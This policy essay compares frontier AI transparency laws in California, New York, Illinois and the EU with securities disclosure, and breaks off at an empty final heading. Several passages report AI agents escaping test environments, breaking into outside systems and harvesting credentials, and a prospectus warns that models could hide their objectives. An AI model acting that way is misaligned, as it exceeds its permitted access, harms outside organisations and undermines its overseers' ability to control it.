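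The amendments replaced the original article of law with a new one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now matches SB 53 nearly word for word on the ten framework topics, the contents of the transparency report and the ban on false statements. New York companies must comply from January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that the final law omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier drafts.

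New York requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A company that wrote "we consider outside testing when appropriate" might therefore satisfy California but not New York, where officials could want to know who tested which models. However, both laws would accept a weak practice if the company described it in detail.

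New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the law. The office may consider further reporting requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. It might use this power to require companies to state the number of attempts behind every reported success rate. The examples in the law are more modest, such as providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office, so a company might challenge a more ambitious rule. California gave no agency a comparable power over what frameworks and transparency reports must contain.

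Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on 6 July 2026 that made Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would require each large developer, starting in 2028, to hire an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Lawmakers prepared this version before the governor signed the final act. The developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor would see unredacted documents, assess the company's internal controls and report any material departures from the law. The company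 would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor would check whether a company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. If one company promises to attack each model 1,000 times before release but makes only 600 attempts, the auditor should report the shortfall. If another company promises 50 attempts and makes all 50, it passes, even though it has tested its model far less. Readers of the two audit reports could conclude that the second company keeps its word better, but not that its model is safer.

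The Illinois bill also called for machine-readable risk summaries, "to facilitate verification of model claims". A researcher could then collect every company's summaries with a computer program instead of searching through long documents. But the bill does not specify common fields, so one company's file might contain an attack success rate and another's a paragraph of text. The program could download both files but could not compare them.

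Lawmakers hope the three laws together will work as a national standard. When Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois account for about 40% of the US AI market. Because the three states use nearly the same list of topics, taken from California's law, a company can write one framework for all of them, and readers across the country will get documents with similar contents. But the laws set no common measure for what companies report under each topic.

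### What critics say is missing

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed SB 53 as a first step but argued that it would be "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the group argued that the state has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments and no standards for whether those commitments are good enough. It also argued that the law would be hard to update if Congress copied it, and that SB 53 itself does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use.

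The complaint about verification is well founded. The group expects that without audits, officials will rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions, and so act only in flagrant cases. Illinois has since partly addressed this complaint, at least for the companies its law covers.

The group overstates a little how weak SB 53's standards are. It claims that a company could write, in effect, that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. But the law defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a statement that a company has no protocols would probably not qualify. A company could still satisfy the law with minimal protocols, such as one short test and a threshold that no model is likely to reach. It could also weaken its commitments later if it published the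 new version and a justification.

The group pointed to New York as a better example, because the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable risks. The amended law contains neither requirement. This change gives some support to the view that states can agree on disclosure more easily than on a safety standard.

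Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* is harsher. It rates SB 53 against ten principles on a four-level scale starting at 0. The law scores 0 on two principles, 1 on five and 2 on three, including transparency, and reaches the top level on none. The analysis concludes that good governance requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, while SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

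The scores are less informative than that conclusion. Some of the ten principles cover matters that SB 53 was not meant to address, such as intellectual property in training data, so a law about catastrophic risk would lose points for omitting unrelated topics. The phrase "disclosure of intentions" fairly describes much of the framework, where a company explains what it plans to do. It describes the transparency report less well, because that report must summarise the results of assessments the company has already made. It also overlooks the penalty for failing to carry out the published plans. However, California's law does not require anyone to check the assessment results.

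### Why supporters call it a first step

Supporters largely accept that SB 53 is incomplete. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step", and add that California will need better ways to evaluate models and must make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. They also want a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

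Some of the Carnegie report's writers know the law well but have ties too close to the policy to be detached judges of it. Cuéllar helped lead the state's expert group in 2025 and now works at Anthropic, which supported SB 53. Michael Chen has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports.

SB 53 can also be defended on political grounds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI have failed while more moderate ones have passed, and argues that Congress should learn from the states' experiments. According to the Stanford analysis, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 contained mandatory audits and a dedicated regulatory board. A stronger law may therefore have been impossible to pass in 2025. That is a good reason to have passed SB 53, but it doesn't justify Congress going no further.

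Critics and supporters differ most over whether the first step will produce the evidence needed for the next one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that SB 53 would "help us all have better data about these systems" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI did not endorse the bill. Ten shared headings should help lawmakers a great deal in learning which practices companies have adopted. To learn which safeguards work best, however, lawmakers need results that different companies measured in a similar way, and SB 53 does not require those.

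Suppose lawmakers in 2028 want to set a minimum standard for resisting attacks, and they have transparency reports on 30 models. If the companies counted successful attacks differently, as Alder and Birch did, the lawmakers could not easily work out what level of safety is achievable. They would have to commission new tests or ask the companies which figure to choose. The case for starting with flexible rules and improving them later is therefore strongest where companies already measure the same thing.

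### California's move towards baseline standards

In September 2026, a year after he signed SB 53, Newsom began to move beyond this approach by signing two more laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with rules on their independence. Before SB 813 passed, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the state had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits.

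On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on both laws and asked experts how to strengthen the rest of the state's rules. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) linked these steps to revelations about people apparently trying to use AI to make biological weapons and AI agents defeating companies' security measures. The order revived parts of the bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

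The resulting proposal came out on 18 November. Under the plan described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI developers instead of leaving this to the companies. Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release. The state could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency, and could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

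These recommendations would become law only if the legislature passed them. Newsom leaves office in January, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom also urged Congress to adopt the plan or treat it as a minimum.

Supporters of SB 53 can present the proposal as the next step they had in mind. But the governor's office justified it mainly by citing dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. It is harder to tell how much the companies' frameworks and transparency reports contributed to the proposal.

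Baseline standards would address the complaint that a company can currently comply with a very weak framework, but they would not necessarily show which of two passing models was safer. To allow that comparison, the state would also need to prescribe the test and require companies to publish their scores.

Congress could restrict what California does next. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would create a federal framework and override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced the draft, but if passed as written, it could conflict with state requirements for testing and controlling AI development.

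## The case for prescribed reports to a regulator

Under the EU's approach, companies report on severe risks mainly to a regulator, in detail and under set headings. A company that follows the Code of Practice gives the AI Office an unredacted Model Report on each of its most advanced models, normally by the day of release. The public may get a summary.

The argument for prescribed reports is that a regulator who holds every company's report can compare companies even if nobody else can, and that companies will reveal more in confidence. Suppose a company tests a model without its safeguards, and the model explains a step in making a nerve agent. Publishing the transcript could help someone make the agent, but if the company keeps it secret, the regulator has to trust the company's account. A confidential report lets the regulator read the transcript without making it public. AI Frontiers'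 *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) also credits the Code with turning the AI Act's broad requirements into concrete standards that push developers towards "measurably safer practices".

### From the AI Act to the Model Report

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Providers must document their models for officials and for businesses that build on those models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm ("systemic risk"), to evaluate the models, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

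The Code describes one way to meet these duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* introduces the Code's three chapters, which lead to different documents.

| Chapter | Who it is for | What the company prepares | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 53) | All providers | Model Documentation Form | The AI Office on request; businesses that build on the model get the parts they need |
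| Copyright (Article 53) | All providers | Copyright policy | Some of it is public, such as information about web crawlers |
| Safety and Security (Article 55) | Providers of the most advanced models | Safety framework and Model Reports | The AI Office; the public may see summaries |

The Model Documentation Form covers matters such as licences, technical design, uses, training data and energy. The Future of Life Institute explains that companies keep the form for ten years and have until August 2027 to document older models. The form follows an annex to the Act that requires some figures, including the number of parameters, the computing power used in training and the known or estimated energy use. Officials can easily compare these figures, but they describe a model's size and resource use, not its safety, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in how readily they help an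 attacker.

### What a Model Report must contain

The Safety and Security chapter deals with danger more directly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Model Report's contents in seven measures.

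| Measure | What the company provides | Number or description? |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 The model and its uses | How the company built the model, what it can do, how people use it, which versions exist and how it should behave | Description |
| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | Why the risk is acceptable, with what safety margin, what would overturn that judgment, and how the company decided to go ahead | Description; the margin has no set unit |
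| 7.3 Risks, tests and safeguards | Risk estimates, all relevant test results, test methods, safeguards and their limits, and development plans for the next six months | Estimates can be words; results take whatever form the chosen test produces; at least five random samples per test |
| 7.4 Outside reports | Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, and the reasons for choosing the evaluators or for using none | Documents and description |
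| 7.5 Changes in the wider risk | Anything about the model that alters the outlook for severe risk, such as a much cheaper training method | Description |
| 7.6 Updates | A new version if the reasons for accepting the risk weaken, and usually every six months for a company's most capable models | Version number, date and list of changes |
| 7.7 Delivery | Access for the AI Office by release, without redactions unless national security law requires them | Deadlines |

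Measure 7.3 requires more than California's law or the Hiroshima questionnaire. For each relevant test, the company must report all the results, the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation. It must compare the scores with human performance where possible, and across model versions and test settings. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. If the hypothetical developers Alder and Birch filed Model Reports, the AI Office would learn that one counted single attempts and the other counted sets of ten.

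The company also has to describe the access and resources its testers had, which should show officials how thorough its red-teaming was.

The random samples help officials check the company's interpretation of its results, but five samples will often miss a rare failure. If an attack succeeds in 4% of trials, the chance that five random samples include at least one success is 1 − 0.96^5, or about 18%. With 100 samples, it would be about 98%. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of samples, and would need to do so to check a low failure rate.

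Under the Code, a company must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but it need not use figures. One company could estimate a 1–2% chance of €1–5 billion in damage, while another could rate the same risk "unlikely" with a "high" impact. Officials could not rank the two companies' models on that risk without first asking the second company what it meant by "unlikely" and "high".

Security reporting has a more specific standard. Under the EU framework, every company must say which attackers its defences should withstand, and these must include non-state outside groups. Samwald and colleagues define such a group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. California lets each company choose the attacker. However, the EU figures cover only the attacker's strength, and companies can describe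 in words rather than numbers how well their defences would hold.

The AI Office may not have the test results on release day. A company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can delay the full report by up to 15 business days, provided it promptly sends an interim version covering measures 7.2 and 7.5. Small and medium-sized companies can also give less detail.

### Who has signed, and what the public sees

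The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier list had 28 signatories, but none of those no longer listed is a frontier developer. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to use "alternative adequate means" to show that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign the code. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list of signatories either.

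Companies that offer their models in the EU must comply with the AI Act even if they do not sign the Code, but they can show compliance in their own way. The Commission expects those companies to face more administrative work and less legal certainty than signatories. Bertuzzi wrote that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But even full adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its legal duties.

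Comparison is harder because signing the Code is optional. A company that has not signed has no duty to write a Model Report with these seven parts, so officials comparing Meta with Google may have to find the same information in documents with different structures. They can fill gaps by sending both companies the same questions.

Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce severe risks. A summary must describe the risk assessment and safeguards at a high level, but the company can remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken the safeguards if published. The Code does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the company makes the first judgment. Companies can publish summaries on their own websites, and the Commission's page on the Code, which still has the July 2025 text, does not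 collect them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

During the first year of the new duties, the AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues", in which it received information from developers and discussed how to improve their risk management. It still turns to these talks first, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained formal powers to demand information, obtain access to models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed this out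 in September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and urged developers to "get their house in order".

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

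Several of these questions cover matters that belong in a Model Report, including security and outside evaluators' access. Officials may have wanted more detail, or information from companies that had not signed the Code. Either way, replies to the same questions could be easier to compare than reports that each company based on its own tests.

Two of the requests reportedly went to OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still questioning the companies about safety incidents in late November.

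These cases also raise the legal question of whether the AI Office can examine testing. Constantin notes that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption prevents this. Developers don't have to submit a Model Report until they release the model, so officials may know little about a model that escapes during earlier tests. California, by contrast, requires summaries of the risk from in-house use whether or not the model has been released.

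### What the AI Office could compare in practice

The Code sets many of the questions that companies must answer. Every signatory with an advanced model must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Officials can therefore check whether two companies both tested for manipulation, whether outsiders took part and what each company did about the results.

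The scales companies use to judge their results are harder to compare, because each company defines its own risk tiers, much as it sets its own thresholds under California's law. For the four named risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and each set must include at least one tier the model has not reached. But two models from different companies could each be below their own company's second tier and still differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

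The same problem affects forecasts. Each company must estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but officials can compare two companies' estimates only if their tiers match. If the tiers differ, and Alder expects to cross its next tier in 2027 and Birch expects to cross its own in 2028, officials cannot tell whose models will become dangerous sooner.

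Companies also choose their own tests. Alder might give its model a written exam in virology, while Birch might measure whether novices complete laboratory tasks better with the model's help. If both companies described their methods in full, officials would see that the scores measure different things, but they could not convert one score into the other.

The AI Office has some ways around this. Companies must use tests that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice that developers accept. They must also be able to justify their choices if the AI Office asks. An official who has seen Birch's laboratory study could ask Alder why a written exam is enough, but would have to do so without revealing Birch's secrets. Only someone who reads both companies' reports can routinely ask such questions, which could push companies towards similar tests over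 time.

The AI Office can also guide all the signatories at once through their taskforce, which it chairs. The taskforce discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. These clauses let a company advance its models' capabilities because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe systems. The AI Office told signatories to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Such guidance could make companies' policies more alike without a new law, but it would not give companies a common unit of risk.

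One rule in the Code lets a company treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if the new model scores no higher on relevant ability tests and has no known difference that would materially raise the risk. The company must know the reference model's inner workings well, which it usually does only for its own models, so companies will mostly use the rule to compare new models with their own older ones. The rule also treats lower ability as evidence of safety, so it cannot show which of two equally capable models has better safeguards.

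Officials could avoid most of these problems by testing the models themselves. They could give Alder's and Birch's models the same dangerous requests, with the same tools and ten attempts each, and count successes the same way. Rules that took effect on 10 August 2026 cover how companies must give access for such evaluations and how the Commission chooses independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

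This would take skilled staff, and the AI Office has few. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. With such a small unit, officials may have to test only the models that worry them most and rely on the companies' reports for the rest.

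### What confidentiality gains and costs

Confidentiality makes some disclosures possible. Few companies would publish their development plans for the next six months, or random samples from a test of chemical weapons knowledge, but both belong in a Model Report. Article 78 of the Act protects the information companies send to the AI Office. Confidentiality should also ease Kolt and colleagues' concern that a duty to publish results could discourage rigorous testing.

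There is less evidence that companies become more candid merely because they are reporting to an official. The AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, and then used its legal powers. But companies have also disclosed little where the Act requires publication. Euractiv reported that many had given only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none. Fear of publicity could explain this, but so could copyright lawsuits and the lack of enforcement before August 2026. Both cases suggest that the power to demand answers matters at least as much as keeping them confidential.

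The public can no longer make its own comparison. A hospital that builds on a model can get technical documentation but has no right to the Model Report, and a summary may omit the test conditions the hospital would need to compare two products. Researchers cannot check the risk assessment for errors. It is also hard for outsiders to judge the regulator, because the public might never find out if the AI Office accepted a weak report from one company and demanded more from another.

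Supporters of confidential reporting can reply that the public still gets other documents, including system cards and any summaries companies publish. The Code also protects some independent testing. Companies must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, except those that qualify as similarly safe, and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow set rules. Companies normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators may publish results that a company would rather keep private, though different evaluators may use different tests.

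The AI Office could further reduce the drawback of confidentiality by publishing comparisons based on the confidential reports. It could state, without naming companies or releasing dangerous details, how many attempts companies typically allow in an attack test, or how many let outsiders test a model without safeguards. Researchers would learn how practices differ across the industry, but a hospital would still not know which company to choose.

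## The case for relying on disclosure to investors

Supporters of this approach want investors, insurers, lenders and business customers to put pressure on AI companies. They argue that a company that has to tell investors about its risks will pay more for capital and insurance when those risks look badly managed, which gives it a financial reason to manage them better. This view is based on US securities law, which requires publicly traded companies to disclose material risks and makes them liable for false statements. The law applies to every industry, so it already covered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft when California and the EU began to write rules for frontier AI.

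### How disclosure could change a company's behaviour

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes four ways for markets to influence AI companies: insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence. An insurer can charge more for a riskier system or refuse to cover it. An auditor can check a company's claims, a business customer can demand safeguards before buying, and an investor can look into the risks before investing. The paper's example for insurance is commercial property, where owners facing higher premiums fitted new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates.

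They use a formula to show how an investor might price risk:

RAV = *E(X)* − *λσ(X)*

RAV is the risk-adjusted value of an investment. *E(X)* is the average return the investor expects, *σ(X)* is the standard deviation, or how widely the return could vary, and *λ* measures how strongly the investor dislikes that uncertainty.

Suppose investors expect the hypothetical developer Alder to earn $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $4 billion. If *λ* is 0.5, they value those earnings at $8 billion. Alder then discloses that its AI agents sometimes break into customers' systems, and investors double their estimate of the standard deviation to $8 billion. The value falls to $6 billion, even though expected earnings haven't changed. If Alder could remove the extra uncertainty by spending $500 million on safeguards, the value would rise to $7.5 billion after subtracting that spending, a net gain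 of $1.5 billion.

That incentive weakens when investors care less about risk, which Tomei and colleagues think happens during periods of AI hype. With a *λ* of 0.1, the same news would lower the value by only $400 million, and the safeguards would cost more than they gained.

Investors and insurers also have to interpret the disclosures correctly. An insurer that took Alder's 4% attack success rate and Birch's 9% at face value would charge Birch more, although Birch's model is probably safer.

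### What counts as material

In US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. Investors lose money when the company does, so the test mainly covers risks to the company. Harm to other people counts if it is likely to lead to a lawsuit, a fine or lost business for the company.

The two kinds of risk can differ greatly in size. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that Alder's model helps criminals do $10 billion of damage to hospitals. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If courts would make Alder pay for only 5% of it, Alder's own expected cost is $5 million a year. A company with billions in revenue might reasonably consider that too small to mention.

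Shareholders' losses are also limited to what they invested. They lose no more from an accident that does ten times the damage needed to bankrupt the company than from one that only just bankrupts it. Shareholders therefore have the least incentive to ask about the risk of the largest catastrophes, which are the main concern of California's law and the EU's Code of Practice.

Materiality also makes companies harder to compare, because it depends on their size. A $200 million lawsuit could ruin a small developer but barely affect Alphabet. If the small developer warns investors about such a lawsuit and Alphabet does not, a reader cannot conclude that Alphabet's models are safer.

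### AI risk in annual reports

Public companies in the US file an annual report called a 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its risk factors section must describe the most significant risks to the company's business or securities. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched over 30,000 of these reports from more than 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". They read a random sample of 385 matches and found only two unrelated to AI.

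The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% in the 2020 filings to over 43% in the 2024 filings, with most of the growth after 2022. AI does not seem central to many of these companies' businesses, since 26% of all companies mentioned it under risk factors but not in the section describing what they do. The passages on AI risk were usually short, averaging 2.7 sentences per company in 2024.

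The researchers sorted 444 sentences from 50 companies' 2024 filings into four kinds of risk. Societal risks included misuse, discrimination, privacy breaches and system failures.

| Companies | Legal | Competitive | Reputational | Societal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 largest US technology companies | 17 | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| 20 chosen at random | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 20 that first mentioned AI risk in 2024 and did not describe AI as part of their business | 9 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

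*Average number of sentences per filing, from Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues.*

Companies wrote most about new regulations, lawsuits and falling behind competitors. Even a risk labeled "societal" could be a threat to the company itself, as when the energy technology firm Baker Hughes warned that attackers were using AI to improve their methods. None of the 50 companies disclosed a risk from dangerous AI capabilities, although the sample included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, whose safety frameworks are largely about such capabilities. Someone who read only the annual reports would not have learned that these four companies were preparing for models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

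Much of the wording in the filings was generic. Meta told investors that there were "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI", which almost any company that uses AI could write. Large technology companies also tended to attribute societal risks to other people's misuse of AI and rarely acknowledged their own role. The study did not systematically measure how common generic wording was, and its sample of 50 companies is small. Its figures predate the AI agent incidents of 2026, so later filings may contain more about safety.

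### What the SEC punishes

False or incomplete filings can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits and criminal charges. The SEC brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in its 2024 financial year and obtained $8.2 billion in financial remedies. On AI, it has concentrated on "AI-washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of the technology. For example, it brought a case against Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company, for misleading statements about an AI product.

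These cases protect investors from companies that overstate what their AI can do. A frontier developer is more likely to understate how dangerous its model is, and vague warnings are as hard to challenge in investor disclosures as under California's ban on false statements. Shareholders have sued companies for saying too little about the risks of their AI use, so silence also carries some legal risk. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think fear of liability may discourage companies from admitting their systems' technical limits.

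They recommend more specific SEC rules for AI, similar to those for cybersecurity. Companies wrote more about cyber risk after the SEC issued guidance, although researchers still disagree about whether the quality improved. In 2023 the SEC required companies to report how they govern and manage cyber risk. A similar rule for AI would produce more detail about process, but investors would still lack test results measured in a common way.

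### What SpaceX and Anthropic told investors

Two more frontier developers made risk disclosures under securities law in 2026. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus. SpaceX filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which covers its subsidiary xAI, with the SEC on 20 May. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced that the SEC had declared its statement effective and that the offering would consist of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total. OpenAI submitted a draft confidentially in June and had not decided when to list its shares, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026).

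*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public. Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. To calculate a failure rate from these incidents, readers would need to know how many tests Anthropic ran.

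Unlike its system cards, which each cover one model, Anthropic's prospectus explains what safety problems could do to the whole company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes three such warnings:

- Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could undermine that research or introduce flaws into later models.
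- Models have become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended.
- A catastrophe could cause more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover.

Anthropic's risk reports also cover in-house use, but the point about insurance fits more naturally in a document for investors. The same is true of the company's admission, reported by Mills, that its success depends on developing the best models and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. A regulator would find this admission useful because it describes a commercial pressure that a list of test results would not show.

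Mills calls the filing "unusually candid". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot", mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary. Both views are reasonable, since Mills compares the filing with other companies' prospectuses, while Mowshowitz compares it with Anthropic's past statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The warnings quoted in press coverage of the prospectus describe what "could" or "may" happen but give no probability.

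SpaceX warns investors even more directly against reading its risk factors as estimates. The company says in the introduction to the risk factors in its *S-1/A*, an amended version of the prospectus, that its references to past events do not indicate whether a risk has already occurred or how likely it is. The general risk factors that follow treat AI mainly as a business that could run short of chips, power or water, lose customers to competitors, or face lawsuits and cyberattacks. The company describes even deaths from a rocket accident as a possible source of "reputational harm and legal liability".

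SpaceX treats harm from xAI's products similarly. According to Satter, Wang and Dastin, it warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive imagery made with xAI's tools. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX also listed the EU's AI Act and the California and New York frontier laws as regulatory risks.

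Investors have pressed SpaceX for more information, but their questions were about value. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter in which SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX had left out Elon Musk's statement that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". The group asked whether xAI had lost enough value after staff departures that SpaceX should record the loss in its accounts.

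A reader could not tell from the length or tone of these warnings whether Anthropic's models or xAI's are safer. Anthropic may have written more because it sees more danger, or because a long list of warnings protects it from investors who might later claim it hid something. The size of the share sale also does not show that investors ignored the warnings, because nobody knows what they would have paid without them.

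### Standard disclosures and harm to others

Tomei and colleagues want companies to give markets standardised information about AI, including data and privacy, energy use, computing power, intended model behaviour, interpretability (how well people can understand a model's workings) and adversarial testing. If companies reported adversarial tests in the same way, an insurer could charge Alder and Birch according to their actual safety, and a hospital could use the same figures to choose a product.

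Even with better forms, insurers could face claims from many businesses at once, because many build on the same few models and could share a flaw. Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds could help insurers bear such losses. Investors who buy these bonds lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds would spread the cost of a disaster, but someone would still have to estimate its probability to price them fairly.

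A deeper objection is that some harm never costs the company anything. Tomei and colleagues concede that the expected return in their formula leaves out harm to others unless someone adds it, and they do not claim that markets alone can protect society. Standardised data would let investors see such harm more clearly but would not give them a financial reason to act on it.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on how a company's products could harm everyone else. It would cover, for example, who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct materially affects. Chakravorti argues that Anthropic's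 disclosures so far describe effort more than results.

Chakravorti draws on a register of 103 AI risks compiled with Oxfam. Its examples include a Dutch fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people and a doctor in Poland who became less skilled after relying on AI. These cases show that people outside a company can be harmed, but also that the statement would be hard to write, because several companies may contribute to one harm and the Dutch case predates Anthropic's products.

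Supporters of market discipline can reply that governments can make harm to others material by charging companies for it. How well this works depends on the size of the charge. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate, it takes in $1 million, California's maximum penalty for one violation, about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover would be about $2 billion if revenue stayed at that level for a year. An investor who cares only about money therefore has much more reason to ask Anthropic whether it complies with the EU's rules than with California's.

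## The case for common tests and report formats

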